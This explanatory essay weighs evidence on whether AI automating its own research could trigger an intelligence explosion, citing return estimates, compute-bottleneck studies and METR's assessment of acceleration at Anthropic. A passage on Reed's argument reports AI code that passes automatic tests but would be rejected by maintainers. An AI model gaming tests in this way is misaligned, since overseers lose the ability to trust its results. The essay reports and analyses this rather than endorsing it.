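He concludes that whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the whole future curve, so no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule it out. He also concludes that a constant speed-up could be dangerous without any explosion, since research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

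### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

In 2013, Yudkowsky explained returns on reinvested cognition with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. Because this number, k, was slightly above 1, the reaction sustained itself and doubled in strength every two minutes. (This k is unrelated to the one in the growth equation.)

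The reaction took two minutes to double only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determined whether the reaction grew, and the delay determined how fast, much as generation time does in Ord's model. Yudkowsky used the reactor as an illustration and said he wasn't arguing by analogy.

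He described three outcomes for AI that improves itself:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Progress may require exponentially more work for each step. If 1,000 units of work return the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.908 units, reinvesting those raises the return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson.
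- **Explosion (k well above 1, with no long delays).** An AI improves its own software within a short time, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's case for the third outcome relies partly on evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not require exponentially more evolution. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to make their brains larger or faster, which makes past economic growth a poor guide to AI. This second point seems stronger to me, because the evolutionary argument rests on a few steps in one lineage, and Yudkowsky himself calls his summary of it "incredibly oversimplified". The evolutionary argument also gives little evidence of how quickly AI researchers use up the easy ideas.

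### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks that defenders of an intelligence explosion have the burden of proof, because they predict fast growth sustained over many orders of magnitude. He accepts that early progress can be rapid, but argues that ideas get harder to find in nearly every field, and that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same decline, since it comes from the problem, regardless of who is working on it.

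He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the remaining tenth stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. Hardware faces physical limits as well. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into a chip makes the chip harder to cool.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became that much more intelligent. As with Elo ratings, the result depends partly on the choice of unit, but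 changing the unit wouldn't explain away the slow progress in weather forecasting, because people care directly about how many days ahead a forecast works.

David Chalmers suggested that a small improvement in a designer can produce a much larger improvement in what it designs. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement.

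### Estimates of r

Economists have since tried to measure the returns. The ratio version of r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles when effort doubles, the extra AI researchers can supply more than enough effort for the next doubling.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects earlier estimates of how much AI efficiency improves with research effort and adds a new one. The amount of computing that models need to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. At that value, doubling the research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed for improvement to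 sustain itself.

| Data behind the estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (earlier estimate) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (later estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central estimates of r are above 1, but four of the five ranges also include values below 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the more optimistic estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

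In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both the range of research tasks AI can do and its efficiency at them to improve fast enough. If AI can do only some of the tasks, doing them more efficiently eventually stops helping, because people still have to do the rest. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't get more efficient, a fixed number of computers has to cover more work.

To estimate growth in the range of tasks AI can do, Tadepalli used the length of task, measured in human working time, that models complete in half of their attempts. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Combined with data on how long research tasks take, the trend implies that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is probably the tighter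 constraint.

The size of Thorstad's bottleneck depends on how far progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of it on others, which nobody has measured well. If AI does 90% of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, people can all move to the remaining 10%. If every task is needed in fixed proportions, as Thorstad's example assumes, research then becomes only ten times faster. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how far tasks can substitute for each other, the limit is about 370 times.

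Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them led to an explosion. That figure depends on ranges that Tadepalli had to choose, so it is not a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

### Whether experiments hold research back

Most of these estimates of r compare progress with growth in research labour. But AI companies also bought much more computing power in the same years and used some of it for experiments. If the experiments caused part of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and adding millions of AI researchers to a fixed number of computers would help less than the estimates imply.

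Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They used data on wages, staff, computing prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The younger companies had fewer years of data, so there were 27 observations in total, each covering one company in one year.

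Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and computing power. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company will use 2^σ times as much computing power per employee. If σ is above 1, labour and computing can replace each other fairly easily, so a growing number of AI researchers could keep progress going. If σ is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually stops the extra researchers from helping. An intelligence explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

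The data gave opposite answers depending on how computing power was measured. The estimate of σ was 2.58 using all the computing power spent on research, but −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, using the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Computing power got much cheaper compared with wages, but the largest models grew so fast that each full-size experiment became more expensive.

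Which version is right depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But according to Whitfill and Wu, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the threshold. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as the largest models grow.

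The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report of how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024, and they assumed the same split for every company in every year, which they say could make the second estimate badly wrong. Chan and colleagues still describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. They also note that training a leading model can take three months or more, which would keep Ord's generation time well above zero unless developers can improve existing models without retraining them.

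### Inside Anthropic

Until recently, almost all of the evidence came from past research by people. Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its research is done by AI. It divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time staff spend on it, and rated how far AI has taken it over. The share that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and hasn't published the individual ratings.

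Progress does not necessarily speed up when AI does a larger share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter in mid-2026 as they had between 2021 and 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had then become the bottleneck.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe it had reached that threshold. It then let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, check this with eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

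METR found that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its overall estimate of the speed-up was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. METR attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI and saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. But it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

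This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that the redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

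Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, yet progress was only about twice as fast. If both numbers were right, λ would be about 0.28, because 12^0.28 is about 2. Growth would then accelerate only if β were below 0.28. The calculation is very rough because the productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, covers only some employees and may be far too high. More productive research may also take months to produce better models.

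Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar extrapolation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

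### A faster pace and a compounding one

A doubled pace doesn't show that improvement compounds. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5%, which leads to another 4% improvement in AI. Each round is 0.4 times as large as the one before, so the original 10% grows to about 17% (10/(1 − 0.4)) and stops there. If each round were 0.9 times as large as the one before, improvement would still stop, at a total of 100%. Improvement sustains itself only if the ratio between rounds reaches 1, as k did in Fermi's reactor.

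*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several such loops together. In September, two months before METR's report, its rough calculation suggested that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. METR's findings are compatible with this. Anthropic was still adding computing power during the year METR studied, so its progress can't show what would happen if only the AI improved.

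The newer evidence meets part of Thorstad's demand. Researchers now have estimates of the returns instead of a story about Turing, and METR has measured an acceleration inside a leading company. But the estimates and the measurement cover short periods, and the predicted growth would have to continue for much longer. Thorstad's objection to extrapolating from one point on a curve still applies, and Ord's mathematics supports it.

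### Whether the gains would reach other fields

AI research is itself a domain, so even if improvement there compounds, AI may not get much better at medicine or management. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that it wouldn't get much better at such work, at least not quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed expects AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests while falling short in the world outside.

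Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they practise. Developers now train them on specially built exercises. At Mechanize, a company that makes these exercises, an engineer spends a week on each one to correct a single weakness. He thinks developers wouldn't go to this trouble if skills spread easily from one task to another.

For most jobs, developers also lack examples of the work itself to train AI on. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, but the written record of running a company or negotiating a ceasefire consists mostly of descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Even a thousandfold improvement in learning methods can't help if there are no data to learn from.

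Simulations have a similar problem, since someone has to know how to recognize success. Reed notes that software maintainers would have rejected many of the AI programming solutions that passed automatic tests, nearly half in one comparison. If tests are this unreliable for programming, they will probably be worse for management. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can know how customers will respond to a new product before they can buy it.

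The obvious reply is that better learning methods help everywhere. A system doesn't need to know medicine or management in advance if it can learn them quickly on the job. Suppose a model needs 100,000 examples of a management decision and its outcome, and a company can provide 1,000 a year. Learning the job would take 100 years, but a method that needs a hundredth as many examples would reduce that to one year. Reed is right that the method is useless with no examples at all, but a system will soon have some once it starts work.

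Reed answers that researchers can't develop a good method for learning on the job without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This seems the weakest part of his argument. Evolution shaped human learning long before anyone ran a company or designed a drug, yet people can learn to do both. AlphaZero's method worked on three games, and language models that practised using feedback on mathematics got better at using feedback on programming. These examples are narrower than running a company, but they show that a learning method can work on problems that played no part in its development. A reader of Reed's essay also points out that models sometimes improve suddenly at new problems after long training, so slow progress on such problems might not last.

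The measurements so far leave Reed's main question open. METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to measure, where Reed would expect progress. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow gains on AI research benchmarks from broad gains in economically useful work for the same reason. Ord shows that if a model stopped making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes there would become infinite, even though it might still be poor at everything outside the set.

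How far gains would carry over to another field probably depends on how that field gets feedback. Suppose a new drug takes four years to find and eight years to test on patients. AI that finds drugs instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight. But if it also chose better candidates, so that half passed the tests instead of a tenth, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Management may be harder to improve this way, because a company rarely learns what would have happened if it had decided differently.

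*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that a large enough increase in research by AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, even after allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. It estimates that AlphaFold did in one year what would have taken experiments 80 years at their current rate. AlphaFold shows how much a better method can achieve in another science, but it relied on decades of laboratory measurements, so it also supports Reed's point about data.

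Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but he expects it to come from using AI throughout the economy, where it can gather the experience it lacks. He allows that AI companies could speed this up by running their own businesses. The delay might be fairly short if firms let copies of a model pool what they learned at work.
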